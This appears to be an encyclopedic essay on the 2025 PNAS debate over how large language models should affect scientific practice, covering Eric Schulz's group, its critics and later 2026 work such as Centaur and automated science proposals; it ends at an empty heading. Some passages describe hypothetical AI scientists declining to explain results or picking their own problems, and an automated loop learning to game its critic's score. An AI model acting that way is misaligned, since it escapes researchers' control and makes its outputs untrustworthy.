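# Eric Schulz and the PNAS debate on large language models in scientific practice

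## The article, its authors and their four positions

In the PNAS debate on large language models, 18 researchers discussed whether, and how, scientists should use the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The debate appeared in January 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a journal that covers all the sciences. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) put the question to four groups. Each group wrote a perspective stating its position, then a response to the others. The cognitive scientist Eric Schulz led the group most in favour of the models, and the linguist Emily Bender led the one that distrusts them most.

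The article is already old for a paper on language models. Its introduction reports that the best models failed to multiply two four-digit numbers when asked directly for the answer. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in 2023 that the AI of 2026, combined with proof checkers and internet search, would be a trustworthy co-author. In October 2026, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that these models can now generate a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

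The parts of the debate that never depended on arithmetic have held up better, especially the questions of who is responsible for a piece of research and what research is for. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, declared that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is conceptual understanding. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, two of the PNAS authors, had made much the same argument about basic science in general almost three years earlier.

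### Background

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens, which are words or smaller units such as characters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows requests instead of merely continuing a passage. The four groups disagree about how much this procedure can achieve.

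Schulz came to that question from psychology. He has a first degree in psychology, master's degrees in cognitive science, statistics and computer science, and a doctorate from University College London. From 2017 to 2019 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with Gershman, who argues against him in the PNAS article. Since December 2023 he has directed the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre. His lab gives AI models the kinds of experiment that psychologists designed for people, a field he calls machine psychology. In a 2024 interview, Helmholtz Munich's *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*, he said he does this because nobody can understand such models just by looking at their internal numbers. Before the debate, he and Marcel Binz, its first author, published a paper in PNAS that tested GPT-3, an early LLM from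 OpenAI, with experiments from cognitive psychology.

Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) released a first version of *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* on 5 December 2023. PNAS accepted the revised article on 21 October 2024 and published it on 27 January 2025, with "advancement" in place of "advent" in the title. It appeared in a special feature on scientific practice, which UC Irvine's *Dialogues about the practice of science* (2025) describes as eight essays on subjects from the reproducibility crisis to automation.

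Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist at Indiana University, belonged to Marco Marelli's group in the preprint. In the published text he is still an author but appears in no group, perhaps because he also helped to organise the special feature.

According to the article's contribution notes, Binz and Stephan Alaniz, who both belong to Schulz's group, drafted the introduction and the conclusion. One side of the debate therefore wrote the text that frames it. The framing is still fair, because the introduction gives about as much space to plagiarism, inherited bias and invented data as it does to the uses of LLMs.

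### Schulz's group: an assistant whose work needs checking

Schulz wrote with Binz, Alaniz, Daniel Schad, Ven Popov and Zeynep Akata. They begin their case with their own labs, where most researchers were already using LLMs in 2023 to revise drafts, help with programming, word questionnaire items and summarise papers. They report that quality rose significantly in all of these tasks, but admit that their experience may be biased and cite studies of LLMs in writing, coding and knowledge extraction to support their claim.

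Binz and colleagues take what one can call the collaborator view, that working with an LLM will not differ fundamentally from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. They acknowledge that LLMs produce errors, plagiarised passages, fabrications and discriminatory output, but argue that people do too and that science already has rules for dealing with this. Researchers should check information no matter where it came from, cite their sources and methods, and describe what they did openly enough for others to criticise it. These rules apply whether a person or a machine produced the text, so the group concludes that they cover LLMs and that science needs no new ones. Researchers remain responsible for their papers whether or not they used a model.

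The comparison is also meant to get scientists to read an LLM's output as they would read a new doctoral student's draft, which may be excellent and still contain a bad mistake. With ordinary software, people tend to assume that the answer is right unless something has broken.

This is mainly advice about how to work, and it does not require the model to have a humanlike mind. Schulz told Helmholtz Munich in 2024 that machines lack a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and that they often generate responses without planning ahead.

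The group worries more about reproducibility than about fallibility. A company can change a commercial model without telling its users, and the group reports that it could no longer reproduce its first results when revising one of its own papers. It proposes using open models, which researchers can download, keep at a fixed version and run on their own machines.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, produced the first draft of the perspective in September 2023 from notes of the group's meetings. The group simply discloses this at the end of the preprint, but presents it in the published version as an illustration of productive use. The journal's contribution notes credit Schulz alone among the group's members with original drafting. They do not mention GPT-4, which fits the group's view that only people can take responsibility for a text.

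### Bender's group: word forms without information

Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, all of the University of Washington, start from the view that an LLM models the distribution of word forms in text, not the information a person might get from reading it. On this view, a model trained on thousands of papers about a drug contains a great deal of information about which words follow which in those papers, but none about the drug itself.

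Readers have trouble noticing the difference. People make sense of language automatically, so fluent text seems informative before they have judged whether it is. A reader who plans to "just check the output" is therefore relying on judgment that fluent output can easily mislead. If this is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who proposes to use LLMs under supervision, because the supervisor can be misled too.

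The group then discusses three kinds of scientific work, starting with navigating science, which means searching for and synthesising published research. The main example is Galactica, an LLM for science that Meta released in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), and Meta promoted it as able to summarise literature, solve mathematical problems and annotate molecules and proteins. Critics found that it made up papers, sometimes under the names of real scientists, and wrote wiki articles on the history of bears in space. Meta took down the public demo after three days, but the code remained available, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reported.

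Bender's group concludes from Galactica that training on scientific papers does not guarantee scientifically accurate output. Galactica is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about what LLMs can ever do, since it is a single system from 2022. The group's other worries about navigation do not depend on Galactica. A summary may omit an important point without any sign to the reader, and errors in current output may enter the training data of future models.

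The group grants that LLMs may be adequate for some scientific tasks, namely grammar checking, transcription and translation, which it takes to include generating code. For most other tasks, it expects specialised models, built and tested for one job, to work better and be easier to interpret. It rejects simulated participants, meaning LLMs that answer surveys or take part in experiments in place of people, because an LLM outputs sequences of tokens and has no opinions to report. Scientists studying human opinions or behaviour therefore have to work with humans.

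Of the arguments Bender's group makes, the one about communicating science depends least on the quality of the models. The group holds that writing is part of research, because scientists form, order and refine their ideas as they write. It therefore rejects the hope of some enthusiasts that LLMs will free scientists for research by sparing them the drudgery of writing. It also objects to how an LLM produces a literature review. As the group describes it, an LLM generates a claim and then predicts which citations tend to accompany that sort of text, whereas a scholar reads a paper and then reports its findings. Even if the cited paper is real and relevant, the LLM's claim did not come from it.

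Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, also hold that scientific writing is a form of thinking. They add that a paper used to be a sign that somebody had put in the work, and that text that is easy to produce weakens this signal.

All this rests on the claim in the perspective's title that science is a social process that cannot be autocompleted. Scientists write papers to coordinate a shared attempt to understand the world, so publishing more papers is not in itself progress. Easily generated text can seriously damage this process. If many researchers ask the same few models for hypotheses, they may get similar ones, and science would lose the variety that comes from people thinking separately. Dishonest authors can send generated papers to weak journals in bulk. Someone with a grudge could attack a rival's work with large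 amounts of machine-written criticism.

Bender's group revised its forecasts between the two versions. In the preprint, the group wrote that the future of machine-aided science "will not be" a universal application of LLMs. It softened this in the published text, writing only that it does not envision the future that way. But it also added a stronger claim, that LLMs are no closer to replicating human intelligence than the systems the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised decades ago. That claim is among the harder ones in the article to defend in late 2026.

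### Marelli's group: useful tools, under three principles

Marelli, a psychologist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, wrote with Adina Roskies, Balazs Aczel, Colin Allen, Dirk Wulff and Qiong Zhang. They call their view moderate. They think LLMs are largely beneficial because LLMs save researchers editing time that they can spend on ideas and analysis, and give them access to more literature than any one person could read. But they also think that some technologies lend themselves to harm more readily than others, and that LLMs could be very disruptive. Strict regulation has drawbacks, and they expect rigid rules to fail to keep up with a technology that changes this fast. They would rather scientists agree on principles of transparency, accountability and fairness.

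Transparency means that authors say which model they used and how, and where feasible publish their prompts and the model's answers. The group argues that readers deserve this warning even though authors already vouch for every word. Nobody can trace how a given output depends on the training data, so no author can fully verify that a generated passage has proper sources. The principle also applies to the models themselves. Older language models in psychology came with a clear description of their design and training, but many current ones do not, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a test or whether the test was already in its training data.

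Researchers remain accountable for their work, which means they must answer for it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. They should decide how to check a model's output before they start using the model, and they should account for the time this takes, since checking a text can take as long as the model saved.

The fairness argument is the group's most distinctive contribution, and it has several strands. Marelli's group first argues that LLMs mostly reflect populations that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and that users cannot easily prompt them to represent others. A scientist who uses a model to write, or to label data, may introduce that bias without noticing. The group fears that this will reinforce existing distortions in who gets cited, further marginalise scientists already at the margins, and influence the interpretation of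 results that bear on social and political questions.

LLMs are easier to access in WEIRD countries, and the best versions usually cost money, so even within rich countries some researchers can afford better tools than others. If the tools help as much as their supporters believe, unequal access will affect which careers succeed and which research gets done.

One benefit of LLMs is that they can clean up the prose of scientists who are not native English speakers, which removes part of the disadvantage they face in a profession that publishes in English. This complicates the group's own rule on transparency, because a "written with AI" label could stigmatise the people the tool helps most. The group's solution is a more exact label that distinguishes using a model only to polish a finished text from using it to generate the text from a prompt.

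So a biologist in a poor country might get fluent English from a free model, but also a weaker tool than her competitors use and a reading list that leans towards Western work. The group does not say which effect is larger. Its evidence on whose views the models reflect comes from 2023 studies of models that companies have since replaced, whereas its argument about price does not depend on any particular model. The group also writes that users cannot easily prompt LLMs to represent non-WEIRD communities, but a few sentences later it recommends adapting prompts to reduce bias. Perhaps it means that prompting helps a little.

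### Botvinick and Gershman: what people should keep

Botvinick, of Google DeepMind and University College London, and Gershman, of Harvard, give the shortest account of what LLMs could do in 2023, because their argument does not depend on it. They agree that science could use help. The literature has grown too large to absorb, datasets have become harder to interpret, peer review is overloaded, and progress in several fields appears to have slowed. AI could make every step of research cheaper and may one day do some steps better than people, including inventing hypotheses.

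Botvinick and Gershman find the prospect of an AI scientist that does everything a human scientist does "deeply unappealing". Even if one could be built, they would keep two things for people.

One is problem selection, or deciding which questions are worth working on. Scientists judge whether a problem is interesting, significant and timely, and those judgements depend on their culture's values at the time as well as on facts. The two authors do not think this contaminates science. Their examples are changes that most readers will approve of, and that came from new values as well as new data. Psychiatry no longer treats homosexuality as a disorder, geneticists no longer frame their work in terms of eugenics, restrictions on animal experiments have grown, and Western climatologists now pay attention to regions they used to neglect.

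Botvinick and Gershman distinguish aligning an AI with the views people hold now from letting it govern how those views evolve. They therefore do not accept that developers could align the AI with human values and then let it choose. Their own example can illustrate the argument. An AI that shared the outlook of psychiatrists in 1950 would have gone on studying homosexuality as an illness. If it had instead moved psychiatry away from that outlook on its own initiative, it would have been steering human values. Botvinick and Gershman want people to do that steering, even where the AI might have done it well.

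The authors also want science to preserve human understanding. An AI system might predict some part of nature accurately without anyone learning why its predictions come true. That could satisfy an engineer, but the authors argue that basic science exists so that people understand the world, and a prediction nobody understands does not achieve this. They do not oppose predictive systems, and they note that biologists use AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to advance basic science. They also accept that AI may come to represent aspects of nature that humans cannot grasp, as it already does in some board games, but they think scientists should still extract as much insight from it as they can.

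The declaration that Tao published gives an example of what could be lost. After someone solves a famous problem, mathematicians spend years giving talks about the result, discussing it and simplifying it, until a textbook can teach it to students. A rapid supply of statements marked true or false includes none of that work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) also follows the same order of argument as Botvinick and Gershman. He assumes that AI will manage research-level mathematics, then asks what the goals and values of mathematical research are.

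Botvinick and Gershman trace both of their reservations to what they call the "subjective limit". People have a point of view, which includes the knowledge and values that are meaningful to them. Because a point of view is inherently subjective, they say, nobody can automate it. A machine might have its own knowledge and values, and these might even match ours, but matching ours means agreeing with our point of view, which remains the standard.

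This is the most compressed part of their perspective, and it fits a little awkwardly with the rest. They argue that people *should not* hand over problem selection to machines, but the subjective limit is a claim that something *cannot* be automated, and there is little reason to forbid what is impossible. The most likely reading is that a machine could pick research problems, and pick them well by some measure, but could not pick them from a human point of view. Whether that matters depends on whether one thinks a scientific question is valuable partly because people want it answered.

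## Is a language model a collaborator or a tool?

Schulz's group thinks an LLM is more like a human collaborator than a software tool, and the other three groups reject this in their responses. Bender's group writes, "These models aren't research assistants. They are tools." Marelli's group rejects the comparison despite sharing much of Schulz's optimism about practical uses. Botvinick and Gershman want AI to remain a tool however intelligent it becomes.

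The groups are partly arguing about different things. One issue is accountability, or whether something that cannot answer for its work can be a collaborator. Another is ability, where the evidence has changed most since 2023. A reader can agree with Schulz on ability and with his critics on accountability. The groups also disagree about whether scientists should want one general model or a collection of specialised ones.

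### Accountability and personhood

Junior researchers and LLMs both get things wrong, but Bender's group holds that only the researchers make mistakes in the full sense, because people can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it. On this view, a tool only produces errors, so its user has to know what it can and cannot do, as someone using a thermometer has to know its range.

Marelli's group compares working with an LLM to supervising a student. A supervisor can correct the student and expect her to improve, ask for her reasons, and learn enough about her values and motives to decide how far to trust her. The group thinks this fails with LLMs, which cannot introspect and have no values, "at least not in the way humans do". A model will give reasons when asked, but on this view they may not be what produced the answer. Users also cannot tell when or why a model will go wrong, especially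 at the edges of knowledge, where researchers work and where the model's training text is probably weakest.

Correcting a chatbot does not normally change the model's parameters, so the next user may get the same error. But the correction stays in the conversation, and the model can use it until the conversation ends, so users can still teach it within a conversation.

Botvinick and Gershman make the most ambitious argument. In Binz and colleagues, they call an agent accountable if it has the final say over what it does and voluntarily accepts rules that govern its conduct. Only humans currently qualify. To treat an AI as accountable, people would have to acknowledge it as a person, and Botvinick and Gershman think the consequences would be bad far beyond science. They imagine an AI scientist announcing that it would rather study some other problem, or that it has solved an important one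 but doesn't feel like explaining the solution. People are free to do this, and Botvinick and Gershman don't want to have to grant a machine the same freedom.

This counts against treating an LLM as a full colleague, but it is less clear that every collaborator has to be a person. A detection dog works with its handler, notices things the handler cannot, and is sometimes wrong. The handler is responsible for the search, and nobody concludes from this that the dog must be either a person or equipment.

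Schulz's analogy serves mainly as advice to check fallible work, for which the authors remain responsible. It doesn't seem to require the model to be accountable.

The group then infers that the existing rules of scientific practice are enough, which is harder to defend. Those rules developed among people who have something to lose. A professor does not rerun every analysis a postdoc hands over, partly because the postdoc's name will be on the paper and a careless error could damage her career. An LLM has no career, so this reason for trust does not apply to it. Trust in a model can still grow with its record, as trust in a student does, but only while the model stays the same. Schulz's group had already seen results change, probably because a provider had altered a model. So a researcher who checks an LLM only as closely as a trusted colleague is probably checking too little. Schulz's advice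 survives the accountability objection, but it is more demanding than the comparison with a colleague suggests.

Hogg (2026) is more critical in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, a comment in *Nature Astronomy*. Agentic LLMs carry out many steps of a task by themselves, and Hogg argues that using them removes human interpretation of the results and will lead to substantial distrust in the literature. This fairly describes a researcher who publishes whatever the agent returns, but it applies less well to one who delegates the analysis, reads the output and then decides what it means.

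### What a model of "word form distributions" can do

Bender's group calls LLMs "simply models of word form distributions extracted from text". Schulz's group replies that this leaves out much of the engineering, namely instruction tuning (further training on example instructions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on people's judgements). For the latter, developers typically train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. Schulz's group says that LLMs' output is "rather uninspiring" without these two kinds of training, but that with them LLMs can synthesise concepts, criticise their own output and help to solve problems.

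The reply is right about the engineering but weaker as an answer to Bender. After this training, an LLM favours text that people rated highly, rather than simply continuing text as its sources might have. But if fluent writing misleads readers, as Bender's group argues, it can also mislead the raters, and the training will then reward whatever misled them.

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a proof is right or wrong however well it reads. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) explains why AI has advanced so quickly in the field. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean. Proofs need no laboratory, and much of the literature is already digital. Mathematics therefore suits machine learning, and the leading AI companies have given it priority.

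The results are hard to reconcile with a low estimate of what LLMs can do. According to Tao, people with enough computing power and access to the best models can now solve many open problems that mathematicians used to think difficult. Nobody had written those solutions down, so the models cannot have been repeating them. Bender's group could still maintain that an LLM has no meanings or intentions, and a correct proof does not refute that. But then "word form distributions" is a claim about meaning, and a scientist learns little from it about whether an LLM can do a given job.

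This background also matters for judging Tao's 2023 forecast, which the PNAS introduction quotes with a few words missing. In the version quoted by the blog AI Beat (2026), Tao expected 2026-level AI to be a trustworthy co-author "when used properly". That condition makes the AI's trustworthiness depend partly on the user.

Tao's assessment of AI rose quickly. In September 2024, after trying an OpenAI model on hard problems, he compared it to advising a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student. By March 2026 he was using AI regularly, including to write code and generate images for his research, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in that story, but Tao goes further in his October slides than the company does in its article. He writes that, increasingly often, the person prompting the model needs no special expertise to get a solution,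 which would leave the human collaborator with little to contribute.

Tao's prediction was therefore good as a forecast of mathematical ability, and perhaps too cautious. But in the same slides he calls AI performance "extremely jagged", with much weaker results on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Most problems at the current frontier of mathematics also remained unsolved in October, even after people had used enormous amounts of computation on them.

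But "co-author" implies more than ability. In a declaration signed in September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists complain that AI solutions are often rushed out without anyone taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work they build on, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. Researchers would soon stop working with a human co-author who behaved like this. The medallists direct much of their criticism at the companies announcing the results, so the models are not solely at fault. Still, the complaint shows that an LLM can supply a correct theorem without anyone having done the rest of an author's job.

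The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that outsiders cannot just tell mathematicians what they want to know and collect the result, because people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to ask. If so, even people who only want answers need more than an LLM that answers questions reliably, because someone still has to understand enough to ask the questions.

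The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants mathematicians to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both together. He opposes keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Tao forecast an AI co-author, but he evidently sees no great difficulty in also calling AI a tool. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) opens by describing AI as a broad spectrum of "computer tools".

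### One general model or many specialised ones

Even a very capable LLM might be the wrong tool for a particular job. Bender's group prefers specialised models for most scientific tasks, adding that these models are easier to fix and that small changes in the input can cause an LLM to make errors. The group also complains that excitement about LLMs draws money and talent away from more promising work.

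Schulz's group answers that people adopt LLMs because one tool handles many tasks, so nobody has to build or learn a new program for each one. The group accepts that some applications benefit from special tools, but thinks they are a modest share once one counts the time spent building and learning those tools. Accuracy alone cannot settle this argument, because it also depends on time and effort. A lab that needs to sort some documents once may sensibly accept slightly worse results from a model it can use that afternoon.

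In the preprint by Binz and colleagues, Bender's group said that LLMs were unlikely to provide "an effective basis" for most tasks in machine-aided science. In the published version, the group predicted only that LLMs would be less effective than other tools. That claim could hold even if LLMs worked well, provided that something else worked better. Schulz's published reply does not reflect this change, and still describes Bender's group as arguing that the future "will not be" one of universal LLMs.

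*General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (Oschinski, Ach and colleagues, 2026) tests the comparison directly in an experiment on elpasolites, a family of crystals with the formula ABC₂D₆. Filling the four positions from a list of 39 elements gives almost two million possible compositions. Other researchers had already estimated the formation energy of each, which is lower when the compound is more stable relative to its pure elements. The task was to find as many as possible of the 3,740 compositions, fewer than 0.2% of the total, that fell below a chosen threshold of −2.26 electronvolts per atom.

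An earlier team had trained three specialised models for this search. With 5,000 attempts each, the models found 40% to 46% of the targets. Oschinski and colleagues gave the same number of attempts to GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model with no special training for the task. It found an average of 96% over three runs. In October, the Fritz Haber Institute announced in *General-Purpose AI Models Accelerate the Search for New Materials* (2026) that general models can outperform specialised ones in this kind of search.

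The comparison was not quite even, as the researchers acknowledge, because only GPT-5.4 had feedback and a record of its earlier attempts. It proposed one composition at a time, and a program looked up the formation energy and returned it with a list of everything the model had already tried. The specialised models started to repeat themselves within the first hundred attempts, whereas GPT-5.4's first repeat came somewhere between the 159th and the 548th. GPT-5.4 did much worse when the researchers asked it for all 5,000 compositions at once, without feedback. A specialised model that could also learn from each result might close much of the gap.

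Still, GPT-5.4's use of the feedback is evidence about what a general model can do. In one variant, the researchers hid the chemistry behind an anonymous formula, and the model inferred from the energies alone how the positions in the crystal depended on one another. It learned from its mistakes, at least during the task, without any change to its network. Word associations from chemistry papers do not seem enough to explain that.

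The test was also easier than discovering a material. The team made none of the compounds, and the formation energies were estimates. Of the 3,740 targets, 262 contain noble gases, which rarely react with anything, so some of these "stable" compounds may exist only in the database. The general approach also had drawbacks. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 did markedly worse, and the cost of running the model grew with the square of the number of proposals because it received the full history at every step.

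Most important for the dispute, the LLM relied throughout on a specialised machine-learning model to estimate energies. Other researchers had trained that model on about 10,000 quantum-mechanical calculations for this family of crystals. To search a new family, a lab would need another fast way to estimate energies, because otherwise the LLM would have no feedback on the compositions it proposed.

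The elpasolite results favour Schulz's group on the narrower question of whether a general model can generate good candidates, a task for which scientists used to train a separate model. Specialised models remain valuable for judging the candidates. The results also don't resolve Bender's point about interpretability. Oschinski and colleagues can describe GPT-5.4's "chemical intuition" from the order in which it tried elements, but they cannot inspect its internal workings and repair it. A company may also change its general model, whereas a lab that owns a small model can keep it unchanged. The PNAS article cites Yax and colleagues, who could not replicate their results with ChatGPT and GPT-4 three months after the original experiments.

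### The cost of checking

Both the collaborator view and the tool view require someone to check the output, so a model's usefulness depends heavily on how much work checking takes. Bender's group observed in 2023 that nobody had published a user study measuring this effort or how accurately researchers check, especially under pressure, and the 2025 version keeps the observation. Marelli's group warned that checking might use up the time saved, and Schulz's group quoted the warning with approval.

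Suppose an LLM saves a researcher ten hours on a literature review with 60 citations, but comparing each claim with its source takes ten minutes. Checking them all takes ten hours, which cancels the saving. The researcher can save time by checking only some of the citations, but then risks missing errors in the rest.

In *AI in Science*, a Helmholtz Munich interview about the PNAS article, Binz said that researchers may spend less time gathering information but will need to spend more time verifying it. By November 2026, he hardly wrote code himself. In *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, he said that he describes a task to an AI assistant and checks the result, and that one researcher can now do work that used to require a team. He finds that agents make fewer mistakes than people on tedious jobs, such as putting data from different experiments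 into a common form, because people lose concentration and an agent will verify everything five times if necessary. He still wants checks on the agents' work because glitches happen.

This routine is the collaborator view in daily use, though Bender's group could describe it as a person using a tool carefully. It is also one enthusiast's experience, in work whose results he is well placed to judge. The agent's repeated checks help most with oversights. If the agent misinterprets a column of data, it may make the same mistake all five times.

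Researchers need to check different things depending on the task they delegate. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the AI research institute Ai2 in November 2026, draws on interviews with 17 scientists. A researcher who delegates a literature review has to look for conflicting evidence that the system missed and claims that the cited papers do not support. For a data analysis, the researcher has to know which methods the system used, which files it opened, and whether the results can be reproduced.

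The effort needed to check a result varies even more. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, though it cannot tell whether the paper credits earlier work. In the elpasolite experiment, checking a proposal meant looking up a number in a table. A newly designed protein needs a laboratory test, and a literature review needs someone to read the papers. So LLMs should save the most time where a quick and reliable test already exists, and Tao's experience in mathematics may be a poor guide to what a historian or a clinical psychologist can expect. Even in mathematics, human expertise will remain essential for work such as assessing the reliability of AI results, according to a release from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026).

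Interviews and personal experience cannot provide the figures that Bender's group asked for, because people do not know about the errors they missed. A researcher could get these figures by planting known errors in a model's output, giving it to scientists with and without a deadline, and recording how many errors they find and how long they take.

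## How much of research should be automated?

In the uses discussed so far, a researcher sets a task and a model helps with it. Scientists could also let models replace human participants, choose what to study, or interpret the results. Bender's group objects to using models as participants, while Botvinick and Gershman want people to keep choosing the problems and understanding the answers. Schulz has since helped automate parts of his own field, cognitive science, but his later papers leave more to people than his PNAS reply suggests.

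### Simulated participants

In Binz and colleagues, Bender's group writes that using LLMs in place of human subjects "amounts to fabricating data". In the preprint, the group made the same charge about using LLMs in place of annotators, who label data, for example by marking which comments are hostile. The published charge no longer mentions annotators, although the group still opposes using LLMs for that job. The narrower charge is easier to defend because a researcher can check a label against the comment it describes, but a survey answer is supposed to report what the respondent thinks, and an LLM's answer doesn't come from a human respondent.

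Five months after the PNAS article, Schulz's lab published Centaur, a model meant to behave like a participant in a psychology experiment (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). The team further trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts record more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as picking between slot machines with unknown payouts. Dirk Wulff, from Marelli's group, was a co-author.

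The researchers held back the data from a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted each of their choices from the ones before it. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. On (geometric) average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It kept its lead on a task whose cover story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and on a three-option version of a task that had only two options in the training data. It also predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better than plain Llama, although the researchers had left such problems out of the training.

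Predicting a person's next choice is easier than taking the person's place in an experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice after a few rounds and switch. A model that always predicts they will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, but if it has to play without a person's choices to copy, it will stay with the first machine to the end.

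Namazova and colleagues then let Centaur play alone, and in some runs it never switched. They compared these runs with an artificial learner rather than with people, but found similar trouble in a task with human data. People try unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, even though its training data included the task. In a card-sorting test that the training data did not include, it made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by dropping the right one. In their own tests, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

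Binz and colleagues had reported a closer match to people on the task with one or six choices. In their simulations, Centaur scored about as well as people and explored about as much. The results may disagree because they rely on different measures. A model can match people's average score without matching how their behaviour changes with the number of choices left, which is what psychologists run this experiment to see.

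A critique from Zhejiang University, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Following the order would have made Centaur's predictions very inaccurate. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, though it did worse than with the real instructions. The critique concludes that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

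This may not be a fault when the goal is prediction, because the participants never saw the false order and their earlier choices were better evidence of what they would do next. But psychologists often change the instructions to see how people's behavior changes, and a simulator whose answers depend so little on the instructions is a poor guide to those changes.

Binz and Schulz have since conceded part of the criticism. In *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), written with Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, they warn that such simulators may use shortcuts, drift towards simulating an average person, favour WEIRD populations and fail on unfamiliar tasks. They advise researchers to use simulators for generating hypotheses rather than as ground truth, and to keep testing them against human data. They still maintain that models like Centaur can produce behaviour that is often hard to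 tell from a person's.

More data may help with some of this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's training set with 208,021 participants and more studies of children and of different cultures. The paper also finds that post-training makes models less like human participants. Post-training includes the instruction tuning and human feedback that Schulz's group credited with making LLMs useful, so the best assistant may be a poor substitute for a participant. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that larger models had a real advantage only on kinds of experiment they were not trained on, so a good fit to familiar experiments is limited evidence that a model will predict behaviour in new ones.

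Reporting Centaur's choices as evidence about people is fabrication, but using Centaur to plan a study is not, provided the researcher says so and then recruits participants. Centaur's developers proposed using it for planning, either to find designs with large effects or to estimate how many participants a study needs.

However, planning with a simulator can influence which experiments researchers run, even when every published number comes from people. Going by the results of Namazova and colleagues, a psychologist who had tried out the task with one or six choices on Centaur would have seen no effect and might have dropped an experiment that works on people.

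### Choosing what to study

Schulz's group sees no need to reserve problem selection for people, and would let an AI system with a record of picking fruitful topics work on whatever it found interesting, within ethical and legal guidelines. Researchers often can't tell in advance which directions will be productive, so the group thinks they should take any help they can get. In the preprint, the AI decides to work on a topic and the group asks whether anyone should stop it. The published wording is slightly more cautious, with scientists employing the AI to do the work.

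This argument is persuasive where people already agree on the goal. If a lab wants a new antibiotic, a system's success in choosing compounds is a good reason to let it choose more. The argument is less persuasive for the choices Botvinick and Gershman care about, because somebody has to judge which topics turned out to be fruitful. Psychiatrists in 1950 would have counted research that treated homosexuality as an illness among the successes, and the ethical guidelines of the time came from the same culture.

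The 2026 proposal by Jagadish and colleagues, with Schulz as last author, is more specific about what a machine would choose. It describes a four-part loop. An LLM proposes an experiment, a simulator such as Centaur produces the behaviour, and a modeller writes cognitive models as programs and tests them. A critic, which would be another LLM, then scores the outcome for "interestingness", and the score guides the choice of the next experiment. The most promising discoveries go on to experiments with people, whose data are also used to correct the simulator.

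The critic would look for novelty, simple explanations and principles that might carry over to other tasks. It is included because the usual approach, choosing the experiment that best separates the competing models, tends to favour edge cases that are "statistically informative but theoretically dull". Jagadish and colleagues admit that the critic could reward showy novelty, or that the rest of the loop could learn to produce weirdness that the critic scores highly. They recommend scoring several qualities separately, including robustness and whether one mechanism explains several phenomena.

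The proposal divides the work between people and machines in nearly the same way as Botvinick and Gershman, although its automated critic seems to depart from their view that people should judge what is interesting. People would define the problem, the range of possible experiments and models, and the standards of evaluation. The proposal concludes that "humans define what is worth asking and what counts as an explanation". Botvinick and Gershman had written in Binz and colleagues that "the choices of what to study and which explanations count are irreducibly human".

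Botvinick and Gershman would keep these choices for people however capable AI became, whereas in the 2026 proposal, the human roles are indispensable because automated search needs them to stay scientifically meaningful. The proposal gives no reason to keep them if a future critic could do without them. Schulz has therefore moved most of the way towards Botvinick and Gershman's position in practice, but he may not have moved towards their principle at all.

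### AutoCog, an automated cognitive scientist

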